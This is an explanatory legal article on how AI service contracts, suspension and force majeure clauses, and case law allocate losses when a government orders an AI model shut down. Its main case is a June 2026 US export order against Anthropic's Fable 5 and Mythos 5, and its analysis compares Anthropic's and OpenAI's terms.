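# How Contract Law Allocates the Risk of Government-Ordered AI Shutdowns

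## What a government-ordered AI shutdown is, and the June 2026 case

A government-ordered AI shutdown happens when a government or court forbids a company to supply an AI model or forbids people to use one. The developer, which makes the model, has sold access to other businesses, called deployers, which have built it into products they sell to end customers. When the model stops, the developer and deployers can no longer deliver what they owe. Who bears the loss depends on the contracts between the parties and, where a contract is silent, on default rules about when a party may fail to keep a promise without being liable.

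The problem was mostly hypothetical until June 2026, when the US government restricted two models made by Anthropic, a San Francisco AI company, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers worldwide. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI site, this was the first time a government intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model.

### The June 2026 suspension

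On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

Two days later Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Officials then spent hours on Friday, 12 June, trying unsuccessfully to get Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that a government caller gave the company 90 minutes, starting at 1pm, to take both models down.

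Anthropic received the formal order at 5:21pm Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening. The order was a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and it rested on export controls, the rules that limit what US companies may send abroad. Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any "foreign person", wherever located, access to either model. This covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He did not tell Anthropic to switch anything off. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, and the requirement would hold "until further notice", in the wording reproduced in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story.

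The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10pm. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available throughout.

Two weeks of negotiation followed. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, allowing a list of organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5, in a letter quoted by Reddie (2026), *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. The list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms. Customers who used it through Amazon's,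 Google's or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait a little longer.

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that Anthropic had trained to screen requests and send blocked ones to Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that it also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and within days some users were complaining of worse performance. A business that had bought Fable 5 for coding could reasonably ask whether the restored service was still what it had paid for.

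### The government's reason and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the restriction, but officials explained it elsewhere. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that one official said on the night of the order that the department had acted because another company claimed to have jailbroken the model. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. Officials also feared Chinese access to Mythos, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. The fullest statement on the record came in July from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office. He told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", as reported by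 S&P Global (2026).

Anthropic complied with the order but disagreed with it. The company said the technique had found a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. It argued that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all releases of advanced models. Anthropic wants governments to be able to block unsafe releases under a statute with a transparent and fair procedure, but thought this order had neither. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic shared the Amazon report, told Axios that the response seemed far out of line with the research.

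The administration and Anthropic also disagree about whether the company could have avoided the order. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Amodei refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). A source close to Anthropic told the same outlet that the first call contained no details, only a demand to take the model down, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Apart from Sacks's post, most of these accounts come from anonymous sources. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask, among other things, whether his department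 had first sought a voluntary pause and had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to respond, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). Whether Anthropic could have avoided the order matters for its contracts because a supplier who could have prevented a stoppage is in a weaker position to plead it as an excuse.

The order's legality is also in doubt. It took the form of an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two problems. The main regulation that Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including China and Russia, but he applied it to all foreigners. And under the export rules, a foreigner inside the United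 States receives an "export" only when somebody releases technology or source code to them. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees an answer, but not the model's code or its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Commerce could reply that enough answers let a rival train a copy, a practice known as distillation. The essay concludes that the legal basis is "novel and uncertain", which seems fair. One company, Legion LegalTech, sued over the directive on 23 June, a week before Commerce withdrew the controls.

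### Kinds of shutdown order

A government can take a model out of use in several ways, and the outcome of a contract dispute will depend on who was forbidden to do what.

The simplest is an order that stops the developer from supplying the model to anybody. The European Union now has such a power. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks, restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that intentionally or negligently ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*. The power dates from 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general starting date, because the exceptions listed in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* set no earlier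 date for Chapter IX, which contains Article 93. *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes withdrawal and recall as the far end of a scale that begins with demands for documents. The Commission may also talk to the provider first and, if the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, make that offer binding and close the matter. A developer that accepts such terms has partly chosen its own restriction, which could complicate a later dispute with its customers.

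A partial order forbids supply to some users or for some uses, but not all. Lutnick's letter of 12 June was a partial order because it still allowed Anthropic to serve American citizens and permanent residents. It is hard to say whether such an order excuses a developer that shuts down for everyone.

Sometimes the order restricts the buyer. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". After that, Anthropic could still deliver its products, but *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the Defense Department and its partners could no longer use them.

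An industry-wide ban applies to every supplier rather than to a named company. From 2 December 2026, for example, an amendment to the EU's AI Act outlaws AI tools that make sexual depictions of people without their consent, or depictions of child sexual abuse, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A firm selling such a system cannot switch to a substitute supplier, but it gets some months' notice, whereas Anthropic had almost none.

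Courts can also stop a model, usually at a private party's request and for reasons other than safety. When The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, it asked the court for a permanent injunction and the destruction of models that incorporate its articles. If the court granted this, OpenAI's customers would be in about the same position as Anthropic's were in June, except that OpenAI would have lost a lawsuit, and its customers would argue that the injunction was its own fault.

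Finally, the government can apply informal pressure without issuing an order. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners before their wider release in July 2026. DeepLearning.AI's article describes the same episode as a "government-mandated" preview. The difference matters because a developer that withdraws a model at officials' request, with no legal order behind it, has made a voluntary pause. But the request may carry an obvious threat. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models if they don't follow the voluntary release process the president laid out in June. One person familiar with the Anthropic letter described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime."

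These categories overlap in practice. On 12 June, Anthropic faced informal pressure in the morning, received a partial order at 5:21pm, and by 10pm had carried out a complete shutdown that no official had ordered in writing. If a contract excuses failures "caused by government order", someone will have to decide which of those events caused the outage.

### The chain from developer to end customer

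Lutnick wrote to one company, but many others had made plans around Fable 5. The supply chain starts with the developer. The next link is often a cloud platform, such as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, which offers the developer's model to its own customers alongside other computing services. The deployer then connects to the model through an API (a channel by which one program sends requests to another) and builds it into a product or its own operations. The end customer buys the deployer's product and may not know whose model it uses.

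Two partnerships Anthropic has announced show how long the chain can get. Tata Consultancy Services, the Indian IT company, is to build Claude-powered products for clients in finance and healthcare, and DXC Technology is to put Claude into systems that banks and airlines rely on. A bank's depositors are one step further down the chain.

Each link is a separate contract with its own price, promises and excuses for nonperformance. In general, a party can sue for breach only the party it contracted with. If an end customer has a claim when its product stops working, that claim is therefore against the deployer, which must then try to recover from the cloud platform or the developer. The loss stays with the first party that has no good claim against its supplier, or whose contract caps that claim at a trivial sum.

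A supplier's excuse for not performing does not automatically pass to its customers. Anthropic could produce a letter from the Commerce Secretary, but a deployer could show only that its supplier had stopped. Whether that excuses the deployer depends on what it promised its own customer. If it promised "Fable 5", the order covered the very thing it sold. If it promised a working contract-review tool, another model might have done the job.

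Many deployers could switch models, since Opus 4.8 and competitors' models remained available, but switching took work. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to check their commitments to customers, their limits on data handling, and any validation that a regulated industry requires before rerouting work. It also advised them to find out whether they were using the suspended models at all. Some software adopts the newest model automatically, and some companies reach a model only through a managed service or a secondary platform, so a firm could depend on Fable 5 without anyone there having chosen it.

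Amazon has an unusual combination of roles in this chain. It sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business, it is a major investor in Anthropic, and its researchers wrote the report that prompted the order. Businesses that bought Fable 5 through Amazon might care about these overlapping roles, but accurately warning a government about a security risk is far from a breach of contract.

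### Breach, damages and excuse

In American and English law, a party breaks a contract by not doing what it promised, and the reason usually makes no difference. Lawyers call this strict liability. A deployer that promised a working product and could not supply one from 12 June has broken its promise, however careful it was, unless the law or the contract excuses it.

The normal remedy is enough money to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had performed. Suppose a law firm pays a deployer $10,000 a month, billed afterwards, for a contract-review tool that runs on Fable 5, and the tool is down for 18 days of June. The firm hires temporary reviewers for $9,000 but saves $6,000 because it owes no fee for those 18 days. The deployer owes it the $3,000 difference. If the firm had paid for June in advance, it would claim $9,000, which is the $6,000 it paid for the 18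 days plus the $3,000 difference.

A party cannot recover damages for a loss that it could reasonably have avoided, or one that the other side had no reason to foresee when they made the contract. The first limit would have mattered in June 2026 because substitutes were on sale throughout the shutdown. A deployer that sat idle for 18 days when Opus 4.8 would have served its customers nearly as well should not expect to recover its full lost profits from anyone.

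An excuse removes the claim for damages and leaves the loss with the party that first suffered it, so the scope of excuses decides who pays for a shutdown. If the deployer in the example has an excuse, the law firm bears the extra $3,000 it spent on reviewers. However, an excused supplier normally cannot keep the price of what it did not deliver, such as the prepaid $6,000, unless the contract provides otherwise. An excuse may come from a force majeure clause, which lists outside events that release the parties from performing, or from the default rules that courts apply when the contract has no such clause.

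An excuse can either suspend a duty to perform or discharge it. Under a suspension, the supplier need not perform while the obstacle lasts but must start again afterwards, and the customer must go on taking and paying for the service. Under a discharge, the duty ends permanently and both sides can make other arrangements. For a one-year subscription, an 18-day gap looks like a suspension. For a consultant who had engaged a Fable-based service for a single audit due on 26 June, it looks more like a discharge, because service resumed on 1 July would have come too late for the audit.

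Nobody could sort these cases on 12 June, though it is easy in hindsight. Lutnick's requirement ran "until further notice", and the only indication of how long it would last was one unnamed official's remark about the next few weeks. A deployer that signed a year's contract with a rival developer on 15 June was betting that its Fable 5 contract had ended. If a court later found that the June order had only suspended that contract, the deployer would owe two suppliers from July onwards. A deployer that waited lost business every day, with no assurance that anyone would compensate it.

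All of this assumes that the supplier promised to keep the model available. Many service contracts contain a suspension clause, which lets the supplier stop the service in stated circumstances, such as when the law requires it. A supplier that stops within the terms of its clause has not broken its promise, so it doesn't need an excuse or owe damages.

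## What AI service contracts say about a legally required suspension

A customer that wants its supplier to pay for a shutdown may face up to five obstacles. It must first find a promise in the contract that the service would be available. The supplier may then rely on a suspension clause that permitted the stoppage. If no such clause applies, the supplier may plead a force majeure clause, and if the contract has none that fits, the default rules on excuse may still protect it. If the customer gets past all of these, a liability cap usually limits how much it can collect.

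Under the standard terms that businesses accept online from Anthropic and OpenAI, most claims over a legally required shutdown would probably fail because of the suspension clause. Large customers such as banks and airlines often negotiate their own contracts and keep them confidential, and those terms may be quite different.

### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to businesses, including those that build Claude into their own products. Anthropic can change the terms on 30 days' notice but not retroactively, so the version in force in June 2026 would govern a dispute about that month. This section describes the current text.

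Anthropic's terms give a business that built a product around Fable 5 little basis for claiming that Anthropic promised to keep the model running. The terms let the customer use "the Services", meaning API access and any other offering that refers to the terms, but they name no model and guarantee no level of uptime. Under clause L.2, Anthropic provides the Services "as is" and "as available" and disclaims any warranty that their use will be uninterrupted. Clause M.9 makes the terms the parties' entire understanding, so a customer could not easily rely on anything Anthropic said about Fable 5 at its launch.

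If it did find one, it would then face clause I.3.a, which allows Anthropic to suspend "any portion or all of the Services" if, among other grounds, it "reasonably believes or determines" that the law prohibits it from providing the Services "to Customer". Anthropic doesn't have to be right about the law. Even if a court later agreed that the June order went beyond what the export rules allow, a company holding a letter from the Commerce Secretary that threatened criminal penalties had good reason to believe it was bound by the order. The words "to Customer" are awkward for Anthropic when an order forbids supply to only some customers, as Lutnick's did. But the clause also allows a suspension if providing the service would become materially more expensive, as it might well if Anthropic had to check every user's nationality.

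Anthropic may also suspend a customer when one of its vendors cuts off something it needs to provide access. So if a government closed a data centre that Anthropic rents, Anthropic's customers could bear the loss even if no order applied to Anthropic itself.

Under clause I.3.b, Anthropic "will have no liability" for any loss, including lost profits, that a customer suffers because of a suspension. In return, Anthropic must make reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access as soon as reasonably possible once the cause has been cured. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the day after Commerce lifted the controls. If it had kept the model off until September for commercial reasons, a customer could have argued that its later losses came from the failure to restore access, which the exemption does not mention.

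Under clause I.2.c, Anthropic may also terminate the contract immediately, with notice, on the same reasonable belief that the law prohibits supply. Otherwise it must give 30 days' notice. Termination ends the whole contract, not just access to one model, so it would have been a poor fit in June, when Opus 4.8 was still on sale.

The customer may also terminate at any time, for any reason, under clause I.2.a, and the standard terms contain no minimum spend. A deployer on these terms that signed with a rival on 15 June would not have risked owing two suppliers from July, because it could have ended the Anthropic contract or stopped using the service. Customers with prepaid credits had more at stake, though they could presumably have spent them on Opus 4.8 instead, since the credits are for Anthropic's services in general.

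Under the force majeure clause, M.10, neither party is liable for failure or delay "to the extent caused by circumstances beyond its reasonable control". Unlike many such clauses, it doesn't list the events it covers or keep the duty to pay in force during them. Anthropic would need M.10 only if the suspension clause failed, and it would then have to argue that the order was beyond its reasonable control. Because Anthropic could rely on either clause, the default rules of excuse would matter little in a claim against it.

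A customer that overcame all this would still be subject to clause L.3, which excludes lost profits, lost revenue and "costs of procurement of substitute goods or services", and caps anything else at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a deployer that pays Anthropic $5,000 a month lost $200,000 in sales during a shutdown and spent an extra $9,000 on a rival's model, the clause would exclude both losses, so its $60,000 cap would hardly matter. For a customer that signed up on 9 June to use Fable 5, the cap on 12 June would have been about three days' fees.

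Under clause M.7, Irish law governs contracts with customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and California law governs the rest. A single arbitrator decides disputes, in San Francisco or Dublin, and customers waive the right to join a class action. The parties must try to settle informally for 45 days before starting an arbitration, more than twice as long as the June shutdown lasted. Arbitrators' awards are usually private, so it may be a long time before anyone outside a dispute learns how these clauses work in practice.

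### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's May 2025 Services Agreement took effect at the end of that month, according to *New OpenAI Services Agreement* (2025), a post on the company's developer forum. A newer version has applied since 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. Clause numbers here follow the May 2025 text. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* shows that the newer version has the same wording on refunds and on the customer's right to leave, and its *Force majeure exclusion for payment obligations* (2026) shows that the newer version still excludes payment from the force majeure clause.

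OpenAI promises more than Anthropic. Its 2025 agreement says it "will deliver the Services to Customer for the Services Term", a sentence that ConductAtlas (2026) also found in the current terms, and warrants that the Services will substantially match their documentation. The agreement also dropped the disclaimer of any warranty of uninterrupted use that appeared in the earlier *Business Terms*. An OpenAI customer therefore has a better chance of showing that a shutdown broke a promise, unless the model is on preview or beta release. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which override the main agreement where the two conflict, give no warranty that such a service will be generally available or uninterrupted.

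Clause 8.2 allows OpenAI to limit or suspend access if "it is required to do so by law". This is narrower than Anthropic's clause because the law must actually require the suspension. If a court held that an order had been invalid from the start, OpenAI's customers could argue that clause 8.2 had never applied. The clause also does not expressly exclude liability, though that may make little difference because a permitted suspension is not a breach. It fits government orders badly because OpenAI must help restore access once it has verified that the customer "has resolved the condition requiring suspension", as if the customer had caused the problem.

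OpenAI's force majeure clause, 16.9, covers "governmental action" by name but does not cover payment. On this point, OpenAI's terms can cost a customer far more than Anthropic's. Under clause 6.1, fees are non-refundable and any minimum commitment in the order form is non-cancellable, except as the law requires or the agreement specifically permits. If a business has committed to spend $1.2 million over a year and has paid $500,000 when a government forbids the model it uses, OpenAI may stop supplying the model, but the business must still pay the remaining $700,000. It could spend that money on OpenAI's other models, but if none suits its purpose, it gets nothing useful in return.

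Terminating the contract may not help the customer. Under clause 2.3, a customer can terminate when an update "materially reduces" the functionality of the Services, if it gives notice within five business days of hearing from OpenAI. It is unclear whether a model withdrawn on government orders counts as an update. Termination takes effect only 30 days later, by which time a shutdown like June's would be over. Under clause 11.3, any unpaid minimum commitment is also due immediately when the agreement ends, unless the customer terminated "for cause". If that phrase has its usual sense and means only a breach by OpenAI, the business in the example would owe the remaining $700,000 on the day the agreement ended. Its best argument against paying would rest on the words "except as required by law" in clause 6.1, which might allow the default rules on when a contract loses its purpose to apply.

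The 2025 text also drops OpenAI's right under the older Business Terms to end the agreement if the law forbids it to supply the service. A long shutdown would therefore leave the customer in a suspended contract and still obliged to pay.

OpenAI's terms on damages are somewhat more favorable to the customer. Like Anthropic's, they cap damages at 12 months' payments and exclude lost profits. But OpenAI's cap has an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, which Anthropic's lacks, and its terms do not expressly exclude the cost of a substitute. A customer that proved a breach could try to recover the extra $9,000 from the earlier example as a direct loss.

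### Why suppliers prefer a suspension clause

Both developers have a suspension clause and a force majeure clause, and the suspension clause protects them better. A supplier that pleads force majeure is trying to excuse a failure to do what it promised. It has to prove that the event falls within the clause, that the event caused the failure and, depending on the wording and the court, that it could not have foreseen or avoided the event.

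A supplier with a suspension clause does not need a legal excuse for stopping service, because stopping as the clause allows is not a breach. It also does not matter whether the event was foreseeable, because the parties anticipated it when they wrote the clause.

This difference would have mattered in June, when a customer had plenty of evidence that the order was foreseeable. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026), a note the law firm published two days after the order, describes months of escalating conflict between Anthropic and the Trump administration, and points out that Anthropic had itself warned at length about what the model could do in the wrong hands. Foreseeability would be an argument worth making against a plea of force majeure, but it would not help the customer against clause I.3.a.

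Suspension clauses are limited to the circumstances they describe. If Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 on the afternoon of 12 June, after the officials' call but before the letter, it would have struggled to show that any law prohibited supply. The broadly worded force majeure clause would have been more useful, although a developer that chooses to withdraw a model will find it hard to argue that the withdrawal was beyond its control.

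According to Mishcon de Reya, most agreements with AI providers broadly permit suspension for regulatory compliance. A year before the shutdown, OpenAI's business agreement covered both suspensions required by law and "governmental action." These terms are hard to reconcile with the claim in Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5 Refund Window Closes June 20* (2026), a news brief on the shutdown, that no subscription agreement for a leading AI model was designed for a government-ordered suspension. The developers had considered the problem and assigned most of the risk to their customers.

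### Uptime guarantees and cloud platforms

Businesses that used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft have to look at the platform's terms as well as Anthropic's. Cloud companies commonly offer a service level agreement (SLA), which promises that a service will be available for a stated share of each month and gives the customer a bill credit if it is not.

This apparent promise of availability, which the developers' terms lack, would be worth little in a shutdown. Most SLAs exclude downtime that a law or government order causes, according to the California lawyer Sergei Tokmakov, whose analysis Terms.Law broadcast in July 2026. Tech Jacks Solutions also writes that standard SLAs almost never cover such suspensions.

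Even without the exclusion, service credits would be small. A promise of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Fable 5 fell far short of that, as it was available for at most four of the 22 days from its launch to the end of June. But the credit is normally a percentage of what the customer paid for the service that month, and a customer that pays by use pays nothing while the model is off. At best, it would get back some of what it spent between 9 and 12 June.

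### Limits on one-sided terms

California courts read a duty of good faith into every contract. The duty matters most where one party has discretion, such as Anthropic's power to suspend when it "reasonably believes" that the law prohibits supply. A developer that used a vague letter from a regulator as a pretext for retiring an unprofitable model would be abusing that power. But courts are reluctant to use good faith to take away a right that the contract expressly gives. Anthropic also does not seem to have been looking for a pretext, since it complained publicly about the order and restored the model within a day of the order's withdrawal.

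A court can also refuse to enforce an unconscionable term. In California this generally requires both some unfairness in how the parties made the contract, such as a take-it-or-leave-it form or a hidden term, and an unreasonably harsh result. Small deployers do have to accept Anthropic's terms as written, but the suspension clause is hard to call harsh, since no supplier can sensibly promise to break the law. A customer would have a better argument against clause L.3, which has no exception for deliberate wrongdoing. California's Civil Code prevents a party from contracting out of responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury, and Anthropic's limits apply only as far as the law permits. A customer that could prove fraud could therefore avoid the cap, but nothing public about June suggests fraud.

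In the EU and the UK, courts can disregard an unfair term in a consumer contract, but a business that signs standard terms has much less protection. A subscriber who loses a few weeks of a $20 plan is therefore better protected than a deployer whose product stops working.

### Refunds in June 2026

According to Anthropic's *Request a refund for a paid Claude plan*, payments are normally non-refundable except where the company's consumer terms provide otherwise or the law requires a refund. Customers in the European Economic Area and the UK may get a prorated refund within 14 days of buying.

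After the shutdown, Anthropic reportedly went further and offered prorated refunds to people who had upgraded to its Pro, Max or Team plans between 9 and 14 June, provided they cancelled by 20 June. This account comes from Tech Jacks Solutions, which relied on a report in Forbes and found no Anthropic page to confirm the dates. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan) gave the same deadline on 14 June in *Fable 5被禁，Anthropic开始退钱了* ("Fable 5 banned, Anthropic starts giving money back", 2026). It reported that some subscribers had received an email about refunds, others had to ask customer support, and anyone who had subscribed through Apple had to apply to Apple. Some users who had paid $220 complained that they could get only half back.

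If these reports are right, the offer covered only the price, and only for the people most likely to have paid specifically for Fable 5. A subscriber who had upgraded in May got nothing. Neither report mentions businesses that paid for the model by use. Those businesses had no fees to reclaim for the days the model was off, and Anthropic's terms exclude the kinds of losses they did have, from lost sales and rushed engineering work.

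Subscribers who stayed got fewer days of included Fable 5 use after its return than Anthropic had first offered, according to TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days*.

### Seven clauses proposed after June

In his broadcast, Tokmakov lists seven clauses that a customer should try to negotiate. He thinks ordinary software contracts handle a government order against the supplier badly because they were written with the supplier's negligence or natural disasters in mind. His criticism applies less to the developers' terms than to the contracts that deployers sign with their own customers, but his list is useful for both.

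1. Service continuity. The supplier promises that a function, such as drafting or classification, will keep working to a stated standard. Because the promise describes a function and not a named model, the supplier would owe a replacement if the model became unlawful to supply.

2. Model substitution. The supplier gets the right, and in larger deals the duty, to switch to a comparable model, with notice and a minimum quality. Tokmakov calls this the most valuable sentence of June, because businesses that could switch without renegotiating kept operating. He gives no examples, but it is plausible, given that Opus 4.8 and rival models stayed on sale. The minimum quality would also matter after a shutdown, since the restored Fable 5 hands some requests to Opus 4.8.

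3. Portability. The customer can export its prompts, logs, outputs and fine-tuning data (the examples used to adapt a model to its needs) at any time, including during a suspension. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms already make the customer the owner of what it puts in and gets out. But ownership is of limited use to a customer that cannot reach its data, and OpenAI generally deletes customer content within 30 days of termination.

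4. Transition assistance. The supplier must help the customer move elsewhere, at an agreed rate or free for an agreed period, even if a legal order ended the service. Without this clause, Tokmakov says, the supplier has no incentive to help.

5. Termination for unavailability. If the service is down for more than a fixed number of days, "whatever the cause", the customer may leave with a prorated refund of prepaid fees. This would remove the uncertainty that deployers faced on 12 June. The number needs thought. With a limit of ten days, customers could have left in June, and with 30 they could not.

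6. Force majeure in both directions. The supplier lists government action against itself or its suppliers as an excuse, and accepts the termination right in return. The words "or its suppliers" are vital to a deployer, which will never receive an order of its own to show to its customers.

7. Fairer SLA exclusions. A legal interruption earns no service credits, but it counts towards the limit that allows termination, and after a stated time the customer stops paying.

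Most of these clauses would cost a developer little to grant. Ending a contract that neither side can perform, or pausing fees while the service is off, costs it only revenue that it has done little to earn. The continuity promise is expensive because a developer that could not supply an adequate replacement would be in breach. Even then, the deployer could recover damages only up to the liability cap, which none of the seven clauses changes. A deployer that won all seven would keep its data and get its prepaid fees back, but it would still bear most of its lost sales.

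Customers with enough bargaining power can get some of these protections. The US General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, approved a modified version of the agreement with OpenAI on 30 April 2026, six weeks before the Fable 5 order. The modified agreement requires OpenAI to refund unused fees if it discontinues a service, and allows it to suspend a service only for as long as reasonably necessary. It also removes the clause that makes unpaid minimum commitments fall due on termination, and requires the government's consent before any material reduction in the service takes effect. The force majeure clause still covers governmental action, so OpenAI would owe an agency no damages if another part of the same government ordered a model shut down.

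## How courts read force majeure clauses when the government stops performance

Anthropic and OpenAI would rarely need their force majeure clauses in a shutdown, because their suspension clauses let them stop service. A deployer is more exposed if its customer contracts have no suspension clause. If a government orders the underlying model shut down and the deployer's product fails as a result, its first defence is the force majeure clause, and the outcome depends heavily on that clause's wording. The most useful precedents involve a roller rink, an auction house, several restaurants and a coal mine.

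Rosenberg & Estis (2022), a New York law firm, warns that a force majeure clause does not automatically release a party. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Force Majeure and Common Law Defenses* (2020) compares force majeure to an affirmative defence, so in practice the party that failed to perform has to prove it.

### What a party has to prove

A party that invokes a force majeure clause usually has to show that the clause covers the event, that the event caused its failure to perform, that it had no control over the event, and that it gave notice and took reasonable steps to limit the effects. Some clauses drop one of these requirements.

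Courts decide whether a force majeure clause covers an event by reading the contract, and the cases on Kel Kim's lease and Phillips's auction agreement, discussed below, show how strictly they read it.

A link between the event and the failure to perform is not enough to establish causation. Alston & Bird (2020) summarise a 1955 California case in which a buyer refused to accept milk because its employees threatened to strike if they had to handle it. The clause did not excuse the buyer because the threat had not made performance impossible. A deployer that stopped using a model because it expected a shutdown order would have much the same problem.

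Courts may refuse to excuse a party even when the clause names the event, if the event was within the party's control. In a 2001 ruling reproduced by Leagle, a New York appeals court refused to excuse a company whose clause listed "plant shutdown", because such clauses protect only against circumstances beyond the parties' control. California judges have stated this requirement more strongly. A 1992 test quoted by the law firm Porter Simon requires an interference that "could not have been prevented by prudence, diligence and care".

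A party can lose a force majeure excuse by forgetting to give notice. *In re CEC Entertainment, Inc* (2020), a decision of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Texas in a dispute over Chuck E. Cheese restaurants, reproduces leases, some of which gave a party ten days to report the event in writing. Two of them also required an estimate of how long the delay would last, and one made the excuse invalid if the notice was late. Under similar terms, a deployer would have had until 22 June 2026 to write to every affected customer and estimate the length of an order that ran "until further notice". A firm that did not know its product depended on Fable 5 could have missed the deadline.

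Some force majeure clauses expressly require reasonable efforts to limit the effects of the event, and California's test of prudence and diligence comes close to requiring them even when the clause does not. A deployer that could have moved its customers to Opus 4.8 in two days would struggle to excuse the other 17 days of a 19-day outage.

### Listed events and general words

Kel Kim ran a roller skating rink in Clifton Park, New York. Its lease required liability insurance of at least $500,000 per person and $1 million per accident. Kel Kim had that coverage for six years, until its insurer declined to renew the policy in January 1986. The liability insurance market was in crisis, and Kel Kim could not find another insurer to write a policy that large. The landlord told it to fix the problem within 30 days or leave.

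Kel Kim relied on the lease's force majeure clause, which covered labour disputes, shortages of materials, utility failures, restrictive government laws or regulations, riots, war, bad weather and acts of God, followed by "other similar causes beyond the control of such party".

In *Kel Kim Corp. v. Central Markets, Inc.* (1987), the New York Court of Appeals ruled against a rink operator that could not maintain the insurance its lease required. The court held that a force majeure clause ordinarily excuses a party only if it specifically includes the event that prevented performance. General words at the end of a list cover only events of the same kind as those listed. The events listed in the lease all interfered with the rink's day-to-day business, whereas the insurance requirement protected the landlord's separate interests. Kel Kim lost its lease, even though it had full coverage again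 by the time the court ruled.

A supplier with Kel Kim's clause would have had a fairly strong force majeure defense in June 2026, because the clause lists restrictive government laws or regulations and Lutnick was applying the export rules. A supplier whose clause listed only storms, strikes and wars would have had to rely on the clause's general catch-all wording.

In June 2019 the auction house Phillips agreed to sell a painting by Rudolf Stingel at its New York evening auction in May 2020, and guaranteed the owner, JN Contemporary Art, at least $5 million. Phillips could terminate the agreement if it postponed the auction for "circumstances beyond our or your reasonable control", including, "without limitation", natural disaster, fire, flood, general strike, war and terrorist attack. The clause did not mention pandemics or government orders. In March 2020 the governor of New York banned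 nearly all nonessential in-person business, including auctions. Phillips postponed the sale, terminated the agreement on 1 June and held a remote auction on 2 July.

JN sued and lost in *JN Contemporary Art LLC v. Phillips Auctioneers LLC* (2022), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. The trial judge had called the pandemic a natural disaster, but the appeals court left that question open and relied on the clause's general words. It reasoned that the pandemic and the shutdown orders were the same type of event as those listed in the clause, because all of them disrupt society on a large scale, are beyond the parties' control and are not the parties' fault.

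Loeb & Loeb's *Second Circuit Signals Broader Interpretation of Catchall Provisions* (2022) takes this to mean that a clause may cover a pandemic it doesn't name if it lists other large-scale disruptions and includes broad enough general wording. The decision drew criticism, including from the lawyer Wurtzel in *2nd Circ. Reasoning In COVID Force Majeure Case Is Flawed* (2022).

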